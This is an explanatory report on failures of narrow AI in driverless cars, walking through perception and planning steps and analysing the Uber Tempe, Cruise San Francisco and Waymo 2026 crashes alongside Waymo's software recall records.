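# Failures of Narrow AI in Safety-Critical Use: Self-Driving Vehicles, Scale and Accountability

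## What narrow AI is and how a driverless car works

Narrow AI means an AI system that does one task or works in one domain, such as reading chest scans, flagging card fraud or driving a car. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task. The best-known examples are large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and agents, which use such a model to operate other software. "Narrow" refers to the range of tasks, and a narrow system's task can still be difficult. Driving is a single task, but a driverless car has to deal with rain, roadworks, children and police officers who wave cars through a red light.

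A use of AI is safety-critical when a failure can kill or seriously injure someone. Much the same image classifier can label photos in an album, where mislabeling a dog is a nuisance, or run on a car, where a mistake about a child in the road can be fatal. Driving also leaves very little time to catch a mistake. A radiologist can look at a scan twice, but a car at 65 mph covers 29 meters every second. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), "There is no click reboot or reload or refresh." Waymo is the Alphabet company with the leading fleet of robotaxis (taxis with no human driver) in the United States.

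Much of the public evidence on how narrow AI fails in safety-critical uses comes from self-driving vehicles. They drive on public roads among people who never agreed to take part, and US law requires manufacturers to report safety defects to a regulator. Medicine and aviation, which have used automation for far longer, offer comparisons.

### One driving decision, step by step

Suppose a driverless car is moving along a city street at 25 mph, about 11 meters per second. A delivery van blocks the lane ahead, and a pedestrian is walking along the curb toward the van's front bumper. The car can pass the van or wait behind it.

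A driverless car first uses sensors to detect its surroundings. Waymo (2024) announced its sixth-generation system with 13 cameras, 4 lidar units, 6 radar units and an array of microphones, which together cover the area around the vehicle out to 500 meters. Cameras pick up color, signs and brake lights but measure distance poorly. Lidar measures distance precisely by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar measures speed directly and works better in rain and fog. The sensors' fields of view overlap, so losing one unit does not necessarily leave a gap.

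In the next step, detection and classification, the software marks out each object in the sensor data and gives it a label (van, pedestrian, traffic cone) with a confidence score. It uses neural networks trained on very large numbers of example scenes. An object that resembles nothing in those scenes may get the wrong label or no label.

Tracking links these detections over time, and it is harder than it sounds. If the sensors deliver ten readings a second, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 meters per second moves 15 centimeters between readings. An error of 10 centimeters in each position could then throw the estimated speed off by as much as 2 meters per second, more than the walking speed itself. A standard tracker therefore projects where the pedestrian should be by now and corrects that projection only part of the way toward the new measurement:

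new estimate = projected position + K × (measured position − projected position)

K lies between 0 and 1, and a low value smooths out noise but slows the response to a real change. The tracker also has to maintain its estimate when the pedestrian disappears behind the van. Losing sight of people or objects causes real problems. One of Waymo's November 2026 recalls followed a collision. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the robotaxi acted on a police officer's directions, and something then briefly hid the officer.

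Prediction turns the tracks into possible futures. The pedestrian might stay on the curb, with a probability of, say, 80%, or step out to cross in front of the van, with 20%. Planning then compares the car's options against those futures. A textbook planner gives each candidate path a cost, such as

cost = a × collision risk + b × rule-breaking + c × discomfort + d × delay

and picks the cheapest. If *a* is large enough, a 20% chance that someone steps out makes waiting cheaper than passing. Control, the last step, converts the chosen path into steering angles and brake pressure, and corrects for the difference between the planned motion and the real one many times a second. Braking at 6 meters per second squared, the car needs about 10 meters to stop from 25 mph. Half a second lost anywhere in the chain adds more than 5 meters.

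Knowing these steps makes defect records easier to read. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo gave two possible reasons why its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones: the software wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards, or it failed to recognize the zone. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error, and they would need different repairs. The flooding defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) was a planning error, because on faster roads the car could slow down after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross, yet still not stop.

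### Learned parts and end-to-end designs

In the older, modular design, engineers build the steps separately. Detection, classification and most of prediction are learned, which means a training process sets millions of numerical weights from examples, and nobody writes a rule for telling a cone from a child. Planning traditionally combined hand-written rules with search, and control mostly uses conventional engineering mathematics. After a failure, engineers can read the hand-written rules to look for a fault, but they can detect a fault in the weights only from how the system behaves.

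An end-to-end design trains the whole chain together, from sensor data to driving. Training measures how far the final path departs from good driving and passes that error backward through every layer, so even the perception layers adjust to improve the driving. Details that no engineer thought to label, such as the tilt of a cyclist's shoulders, can then influence the path. But the data passed between layers may be long strings of numbers with no clear meaning, which makes it hard to tell which step went wrong.

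Thirumalai told Axios that rivals' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Yet Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo's commercial fleet is now also controlled by a model trained end to end, like the systems at Tesla and the British developer Wayve. Both claims can be true, because a system trained end to end can still be run with checks. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), its model still produces explicit objects and a map of the lanes alongside the opaque numbers, and the onboard software uses them to check for safety while the car drives. This description of the checks comes from Waymo itself, which has a commercial reason to stress how it differs from its rivals.

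The same model has two halves. A sensor-fusion encoder merges camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, while a vision-language model, which handles images and text together, works more slowly on rare scenes. Waymo (2026) calls this "thinking fast and slow". In slides for the MLSys machine-learning conference, Waymo showed both halves feeding one decoder that outputs driving actions and forecasts what other road users will do, so prediction and planning are no longer separate components. Vision-language models come from general-purpose AI, which makes the distinction between narrow and general-purpose AI a little less clear. But the car still does only one job, so it is narrow AI by the definition above.

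### Whether a human must supervise

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. For the study of failures one boundary counts most, the one between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2 the system steers and brakes while a human must supervise throughout; the usual name is driver assistance. From Level 3 up, hardware and software do the whole driving task within set conditions, and the name is automated driving system. (A Level 3 system may still ask the person in the seat to take over. Level 4 needs no such person, and Level 5 would work anywhere.)

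Tesla sells driver assistance to car owners and also runs robotaxis. Its robotaxis in Dallas have operated around the clock with an empty driver's seat since November 11, 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). A crash statistic or court ruling about driver assistance is a poor guide to robotaxis. With driver assistance, the human is the backup for every software error, and the human's inattention is itself a failure, while a robotaxi has no human backup on board.

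A driverless car relies on a set of limits and supports. One limit is the operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times in which the automated driving system is meant to work. Companies widen this domain as the technology matures. Waymo (2026) announced driverless operation with its sixth-generation system as a step toward operating in places with extreme winter weather. Companies can also narrow the domain quickly. While Waymo worked on a permanent repair for the flooding defect, it tightened the weather limits and updated the maps of all affected vehicles by April 20, 2026, according to a letter from NHTSA.

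When a vehicle cannot continue its trip, it should enter a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which it is usually stopped. Stopping at the curb is better than stopping in a traffic lane, but both can qualify. The risk is minimal compared with driving on with a fault, but a car stopped in front of a fire station is still a hazard.

The human help that remains is remote assistance, in which staff at a distance supply information the vehicle's software requests or suggest a path, while the software keeps control of the steering and brakes. Waymo calls these workers "fleet response" agents, according to the Cyprus Mail. Press reports often call this work "teleoperation", but that word also covers a human steering the car over a video link, which is a different job with different risks.

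Over-the-air updates deliver new software to the cars through a wireless network. Waymo owns its vehicles, so it can fix the software across the whole fleet without waiting for owners to visit a garage. But because the cars run identical software, an undetected mistake is present in every one of them. When several units fail from one shared cause, such as a software fault or a lost network, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

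### Four sources of failure

Broken hardware or code is the most familiar source of failure. A lidar unit stops working, a connector comes loose, or a programming error makes the software do something its designers never intended. Reliability engineers have dealt with such faults for decades, mainly through backup components and self-tests.

The second source of failure is a situation the designers did not foresee, where every part works as designed but the design is inadequate. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a rolling roadblock, in which California Highway Patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic. Most drivers who meet one for the first time are puzzled, slow down and stay behind, but a Waymo robotaxi tried to pass. Testing can reduce the number of such surprises, but nobody can list them all in advance, and each new city adds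 more. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) attributes the company's recent troubles to these unforeseen situations.

A coding fault can be hard to tell from a gap in the design. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its vehicles would stop for a school bus and then set off again before its lights had stopped flashing or its stop arm had folded in. Whether that is a coding fault or a design gap depends on what the engineers had specified, which outsiders rarely see.

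The third source is human error in supervision or support. The person behind the wheel of a car with driver assistance may look at a phone, or a remote assistant may misread a camera image and give the wrong answer. Removing the driver moves human error to other places, such as the support center and the depot where technicians clean and calibrate the sensors.

A car can also lose an outside service it depends on, such as the mobile network, satellite positioning, the power grid or the remote-assistance center. In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first, and the requests came in faster than the staff could answer. Cars stood at intersections with their hazard lights on, though nothing in them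 had broken. This case also belongs partly under the second heading, because the outage overloaded the human support. Waymo told reporters that it had set up its confirmation process during early deployment and was now refining it to match its current scale.

### Fleets and trips in late 2026

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's November 2026 recall filings covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet. The company had a little over 2,500 at the time of the San Francisco blackout eleven months earlier. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, of an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. That target looks doubtful, because Waymo would have to add about 3,500 cars in the remaining six weeks.

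Waymo's weekly paid trips rose from about 50,000 in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, across 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which cites TechCrunch. State data are firmer but cover only California. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, and notes that nearly half the miles carried no passenger. The fleet is also unevenly spread across cities. Bloomberg estimates cited by Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and about 50 in Orlando at the start of September.

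The size of Tesla's driverless fleet is harder to measure, because the best public source is a Texas register of vehicles allowed to operate without a driver, and a registered car may not be carrying passengers. Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* found 1,556 Teslas on the register on November 25. A day later Tesla added a record 285 Cybercabs, its two-seat model without a steering wheel or pedals. Hale (2026) reports in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs then registered. Riders will miss some cars, so at least 518 Cybercabs were on the road.

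Baidu, the Chinese search company, measures its Apollo Go service by distance. According to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026), the service had a presence in 30 cities by October and logged about 34 million kilometers of automated driving in the third quarter, bringing its total to more than 390 million. These figures do not separate trips with an empty driver's seat from trips with staff aboard, so they are hard to compare with Waymo's ride counts. Zoox, a smaller service owned by Amazon, has carried more than 1 million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas in vehicles with no steering wheel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026), which does not give a fleet size.

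### Who oversees them

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, can investigate suspected defects and order recalls, including software recalls, in which the manufacturer repairs a safety defect by changing the software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to establish their causes and makes recommendations, which it cannot enforce. State regulators decide who may operate on their roads and on what terms. For example, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, 2026. NHTSA and the NTSB each opened an investigation after a Waymo vehicle struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

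## Crash investigations: what went wrong inside single vehicles

A self-driving car records what its sensors detected, how the software labeled each object and which path the planner chose, so investigators can often trace a crash to a particular step. How much of this becomes public varies. The NTSB published a full report on Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. Much of what the public knows about Cruise's 2023 crash in San Francisco comes from reviews the company commissioned. For two Waymo collisions in 2026, only preliminary findings, company filings and press accounts are available so far.

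### Tempe, March 2018

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing an automated driving system in modified Volvo SUVs, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of these cars was driving itself along North Mill Avenue at about 45 mph, the speed limit. A 49-year-old woman was walking a bicycle across the road at a spot with no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

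According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 meters) away. The system reported no sensor failure. But the software never labeled her as a pedestrian, and its label for her kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted path |
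|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

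The changing labels were so harmful because the software predicted an object's movement by combining its likely goal with its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it. For example, the software would normally assign a vehicle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the history. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the prediction fell back to "static". When a label lasted long enough for a new track to form, the software applied the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the lane next to the car's. She was walking across the road toward the car's lane the whole time.

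The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's measured movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people jaywalk. Its operator training used motorized dummies to simulate jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered real ones.

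At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered an emergency, which Uber had defined as a situation needing either braking harder than 7 meters per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed a one-second pause called "action suppression". The pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid the woman within its braking limits. The design allowed maximum braking only to prevent a collision, not to lessen the impact, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

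A rough calculation shows how much the pause mattered. The car was about 22 meters from the woman when it began. With speed *v*₀, deceleration *a* and distance *d*, the speed at impact follows from

*v*² = *v*₀² − 2*ad*

Without the pause, braking from 43 mph (19.3 meters per second) at the software's limit of 7 meters per second squared, the car would have hit her at about 18 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 meters per second squared each second, so removing the pause alone would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. The time lost earlier mattered far more, because 3.9 seconds before impact the car was still 74 meters away and could have stopped in about 42 meters under both limits.

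The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, one of two potential backups, could detect pedestrians but was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo sells the braking system. The incompatibility was solvable, since Uber changed its radar frequency after the crash and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority.

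The other backup was the operator. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. In a police test at the same time of night, an officer in the same car could see a stand-in for the victim from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

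Her behavior is an extreme example of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop monitoring a system that nearly always works. She had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, with a tablet to simplify the note-taking, which let it put more cars on the road. Uber's Tempe site employed 254 operators. A camera filmed the operators, but managers seldom looked at the recordings. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and Uber fired nine and retrained nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash. Uber's self-driving group also had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety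 plan.

The NTSB, which does not decide legal blame, named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. That ranking is debatable. If infrequent checks caught 18 people using their phones, Uber could have foreseen that an operator would be distracted, yet its software relied on the operator in emergencies where it would not brake hard.

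Uber's repairs closely matched the failures. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for jaywalking, and braked hard even when it could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber also removed the pause and put a second person back in the car. Uber reported that, in a simulation of the same crash, the revised software recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Uber ran this test itself on a crash it already knew in detail, so the result shows that the known faults were fixed but gives little evidence about unknown ones.

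### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company. On October 2, 2023, a human driver struck a woman in the lane next to a Cruise robotaxi. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the human-driven car was one car length ahead of the robotaxi and that the impact threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her.

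Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the technical cause, determined that up to this point the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Exponent also concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident.

The failure came after the collision, when the car stopped and then started moving again with the woman trapped underneath, as Luu describes in notes on a law firm's companion report. It dragged her 20 feet (6 meters), and she survived with serious injuries. Axios reports that the software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found three errors behind this: the system failed to detect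 where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and had its own position wrong.

Pulling over is usually right after a side scrape, but the software had to identify what it had hit before it could safely choose between stopping and moving. A moment earlier, it had been tracking a pedestrian directly ahead. A human driver who hits someone and then cannot see them would assume that they are under the car or beside it. Engineers could write a similar rule for a robotaxi: if a tracked person disappears at the moment of a collision, the car stays still until somebody has checked. The software would not need to work out which side of the car was hit to follow this rule.

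California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because, according to Cruise, the company had not disclosed in a meeting the morning after the crash that the car had pulled forward and dragged the woman. Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the media. Koopman (2024), whose paper draws mainly on the two commissioned reports, notes that Cruise removed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce.

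Cruise paid for these reviews, which raises doubts about how far they can be trusted. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't mention those at General Motors. Exponent's technical review is public only in redacted form. Exponent's account of the drag is credible partly because it was so damaging to Cruise. Its finding that the first contact was unforeseeable deserves more caution because it helped Cruise.

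### A police officer's signal, May 2026

The collision behind Waymo's November 2026 recall over police hand signals was much less serious. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* describes it, drawing on Waymo's filing. On May 8, 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand, an officer signaled a robotaxi to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. Once the intersection seemed clear, the car drove into it and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

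Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes what is probably the same event, though a redaction hides the exact day. According to the report, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped in May 2026 at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic. It moved off after the cross traffic cleared and hit a passenger car. The report lists a speed of 8 mph and no injuries.

TecnoAndroid plausibly attributes the failure to memory, saying the system lost sight of the officer and did not retain his gesture. But a planning fault could also explain the events. The software may have kept a record of the officer and his signal, then treated an empty intersection as permission to go. The system would need to store the instruction for longer to fix a memory fault, or follow a stricter rule about what cancels it to fix a planning fault.

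A self-driving vehicle has to keep following an instruction after it loses sight of the person who gave it. For example, a police officer's order to stop applies until the officer waves the driver on or another signal replaces it, even if a truck blocks the view for half a minute. A standard tracker does not by itself keep such an order in force. It estimates where a hidden pedestrian is, and that estimate becomes less reliable as time passes, while the order still applies in full.

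The collision also involved a more ordinary risk, because the car entered the intersection while a large object blocked part of its view and hid another vehicle. If the software had remembered the officer's signal, the car would have stayed put and avoided the collision, but the same blind spot could cause a crash at an intersection without police.

Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, according to TecnoAndroid, and finished on November 6, according to The Straits Times. That was 182 days after the collision. TecnoAndroid attributes the late disclosure partly to talks between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic signals.

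### Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The empty car then turned left onto 24th Street. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queued in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one, moved to its front and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban. The robotaxi, traveling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, walked to the curb and reported minor injuries.

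Waymo presented the car's response as a success in a statement quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The company said its system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and cut the car's speed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The preliminary findings confirm the 17 mph but give no speed at impact, and the NTSB did not determine the cause.

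Waymo's comparison starts when the child comes into view and takes the car's speed of 17 mph as given. In the investigation opened by *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA is examining whether the car exercised appropriate caution before that point, given that it was near a school during drop-off, with children around. The regulator also intends to examine how the system is supposed to behave in school zones and neighboring areas.

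Driving 2 mph slower might have prevented the collision, according to the formula from the Tempe crash. By Waymo's own figures, the car slowed from 17 mph to 6, so its braking removed 17² − 6² = 253 from the square of its speed. At 15 mph, the squared speed is only 225, so a car that started braking at the same spot and equally hard would have stopped just short of the child. This calculation ignores the child's movement, which would have put her somewhere else by the time a slower car arrived.

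The NTSB places the collision in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 meters) past the end of a 15-mph zone, so the car was within the limit when it hit the child. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was probably speeding moments before, since it was going 17 mph so soon after leaving the slower zone. That may be right, but the published figures don't establish it. A car that left the slower zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 with ordinary acceleration and still had room to brake as Waymo describes. The car's speed log would settle the question.

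Obeying the law is only part of driving safely near a school. Riggs, who directs a University of San Francisco initiative on autonomous vehicles and cities, notes in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos follow the speed limit in school zones and many humans do not. He says the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. The robotaxi may therefore have done well compared with the usual driver on that street. But a parent who has seen children climb out of cars there every morning might have been driving at 10 mph. Waymo's model tests how quickly a driver reacts, while a careful driver's main advantage at a school is having already slowed down.

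The two agencies also describe the scene differently, which affects this judgment. NHTSA wrote in January that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from a school surveillance camera and the robotaxi, described vehicles queued at a stop sign and the child getting out of one of them. A row of cars outside a school at 8:30 in the morning strongly suggests that children may be getting out, more than a single double-parked SUV would. In late November 2026, The Straits Times mentioned both federal investigations but reported no result from either.

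After the impact the robotaxi stopped almost immediately and stayed there, as Cruise's car should have done. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911 and only later gave the car directions to move to the curb.

### Information that the cars had and lost

In Tempe, San Francisco and at the police-controlled intersection, the car had useful information and then failed to use it. Uber's sensors had recorded enough positions to show a person crossing the road, but the software deleted them whenever it changed its classification of her. Cruise's system tracked the pedestrian correctly until the moment its car hit her. Waymo's robotaxi obeyed the officer's signal but later drove off as if there had been none. In Tempe, extra cameras or a longer-range lidar might have helped by making the classification steadier, but the more direct remedy was to keep the recorded positions when the classification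 changed.

Designers have reasons to discard old information. A car that keeps reacting to every object it once detected will brake for people who have since left. Uber added its one-second pause for the same reason, to avoid reacting to false alarms. It is harder to decide what the system should assume when it is no longer sure. Uber's software assumed that a newly relabeled object was standing still, and Cruise's treated the collision as one after which the car could safely move. In both cases, an uncertain or mistaken judgment led to the less cautious action. A safer default would treat a person as still present, or an order as still in force, until there is positive evidence to the contrary, though this would cause unnecessary stops.

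Human checks meant to make a car safer can also replace a correct response with a wrong one. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped on its own for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It then queried remote assistance about whether the bus had active signals. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the worker answered "No" and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

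On present evidence, the Santa Monica collision does not fit the pattern. The child was hidden, and the car braked once it detected her. Nothing in the preliminary findings suggests that the software lost track of her. The dispute is over how much weight the system should give, before any child is visible, to clues such as a school, the time of day and a line of waiting cars.

### Why four crashes cannot give a crash rate

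Detailed investigations are very good at identifying causes. Uber's engineers could never have learned from an overall crash statistic that their software erased an object's history when it changed the object's label, and they could fix that fault once they knew of it. But a case report starts with a crash, so it contains no information about similar trips that ended without one.

The Tempe crash shows how little one death can establish about a fatality rate. According to the NTSB, Uber's test fleet had driven the 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, which makes roughly 560,000 miles with one death. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number of deaths over that distance runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the top is more than 200 times the bottom. Even this interval overstates the certainty, since people examine this route only because someone died on it.

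Counting minor crashes gives larger numbers, but they are also hard to interpret. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car. Human drivers may have been at fault, or the test cars may have braked in ways that surprised the drivers behind them. Judging how safe the test cars were relative to human drivers would also require the number of miles driven and a comparable count for humans.

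Robotaxi and human crash counts are hard to compare because companies must report even minor robotaxi collisions that a human driver might never mention to the police. For *Rise of the machines*, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) had to read the descriptions of driverless crashes and judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They also needed mileage data from Waymo and the federal government. In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, Espeland (2026) presented results from crash reports that NHTSA had collected as descriptive statistics and made no safety claims. Even if Waymo is right that its car in Santa Monica hit the child more gently than an attentive human would have, that does not establish whether its cars hit children more or less often than human drivers do.

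## Recall records: the same fault in every car

In an ordinary car recall, often only some of the vehicles have the bad part, so the manufacturer estimates what share is defective. Waymo put that share at 100% in its NHTSA filings about school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones, because all the recalled cars ran the faulty software. Recall filings show the same fault across many cars, and sometimes after the repair date, whereas crash investigators study how one car went wrong.

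The date of a recall does not reliably show when the cars were fixed. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that US law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA of a safety defect even if it has already fixed it. In that case, Waymo's software sometimes failed to detect thin barriers such as chains and gates, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024. Waymo had updated every affected car months before it filed the recall.

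| Fault | Cars recalled | First response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 (December 2025) | New software, November 5–17, 2025 | More violations; NHTSA began reviewing the repair in November 2026 |
| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 (May 2026) | Tighter operating limits, April 20, 2026 | Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 (June 2026) | Freeway restrictions, then new software, June 16–29, 2026 | Eleven entries into closed lanes, October 1 to November 9 |
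| Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 (November 2026) | No freeway trips | Software repair unfinished in late November |

### School buses: an update that created the fault

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off and the stop arm folds in. Waymo's engineers had also programmed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In its filing, Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

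According to Waymo, the courtesy rule had not caused this behavior before. The old rule and the new prediction method were dangerous only together, and engineers can easily miss such a fault if they test each part separately. The fault had reached the cars in an over-the-air update, and Waymo later sent out the repair the same way.

The release was on most of the fleet by mid-September. Waymo dates the first known case to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had folded in. NHTSA learned from a media report of a case in Atlanta on the same day, possibly the same one, though the descriptions differ. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped on a side street, then steered around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near students who were getting off. NHTSA knew of only this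 incident when it opened an investigation on October 17, but it noted that Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week and judged it highly likely that there had been others.

The Austin school district reported 19 cases of Waymo cars not stopping for school buses since the start of the school year, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In one case, a student was allegedly still crossing the road. Atlanta's school district reported six cases between May and November 11, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

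Waymo's engineers identified the behavior in October while looking into a rise in such cases. On October 30 a company safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and the cars received it between November 5 and 17. Updating every car took 56 days from the first known case, 38 before the committee's decision and 18 after it.

### Violations after the repair

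In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the Austin district wrote that "Waymo's software updates are clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required." The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when the school buses run, and a district spokesperson said the company refused. By January 2026 Austin's total had reached about two dozen improper passes, at least four of them after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

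The update seems to have reduced the violations without ending them. Before it, Waymo's cars committed about 1.5 violations a week in Austin, by the count in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. Afterward, they committed four in roughly six weeks of classes, excluding holidays, or about 0.7 a week. With so few cases, the true improvement could be much smaller or larger.

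At least one of the January violations had a different cause. On January 12, a remote assistance worker gave a wrong answer to a car that had correctly stopped for a bus in Austin. The November update had kept the software from ranking courtesy above waiting, but it could do little about wrong information from a human.

The software may also have had trouble reading the buses' lights. Waymo met the Austin district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions", according to Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*. If the first of Atlanta's six cases did happen in May, it came three months before the release that Waymo identified as the source of the fault, so fixing that release might not have prevented it.

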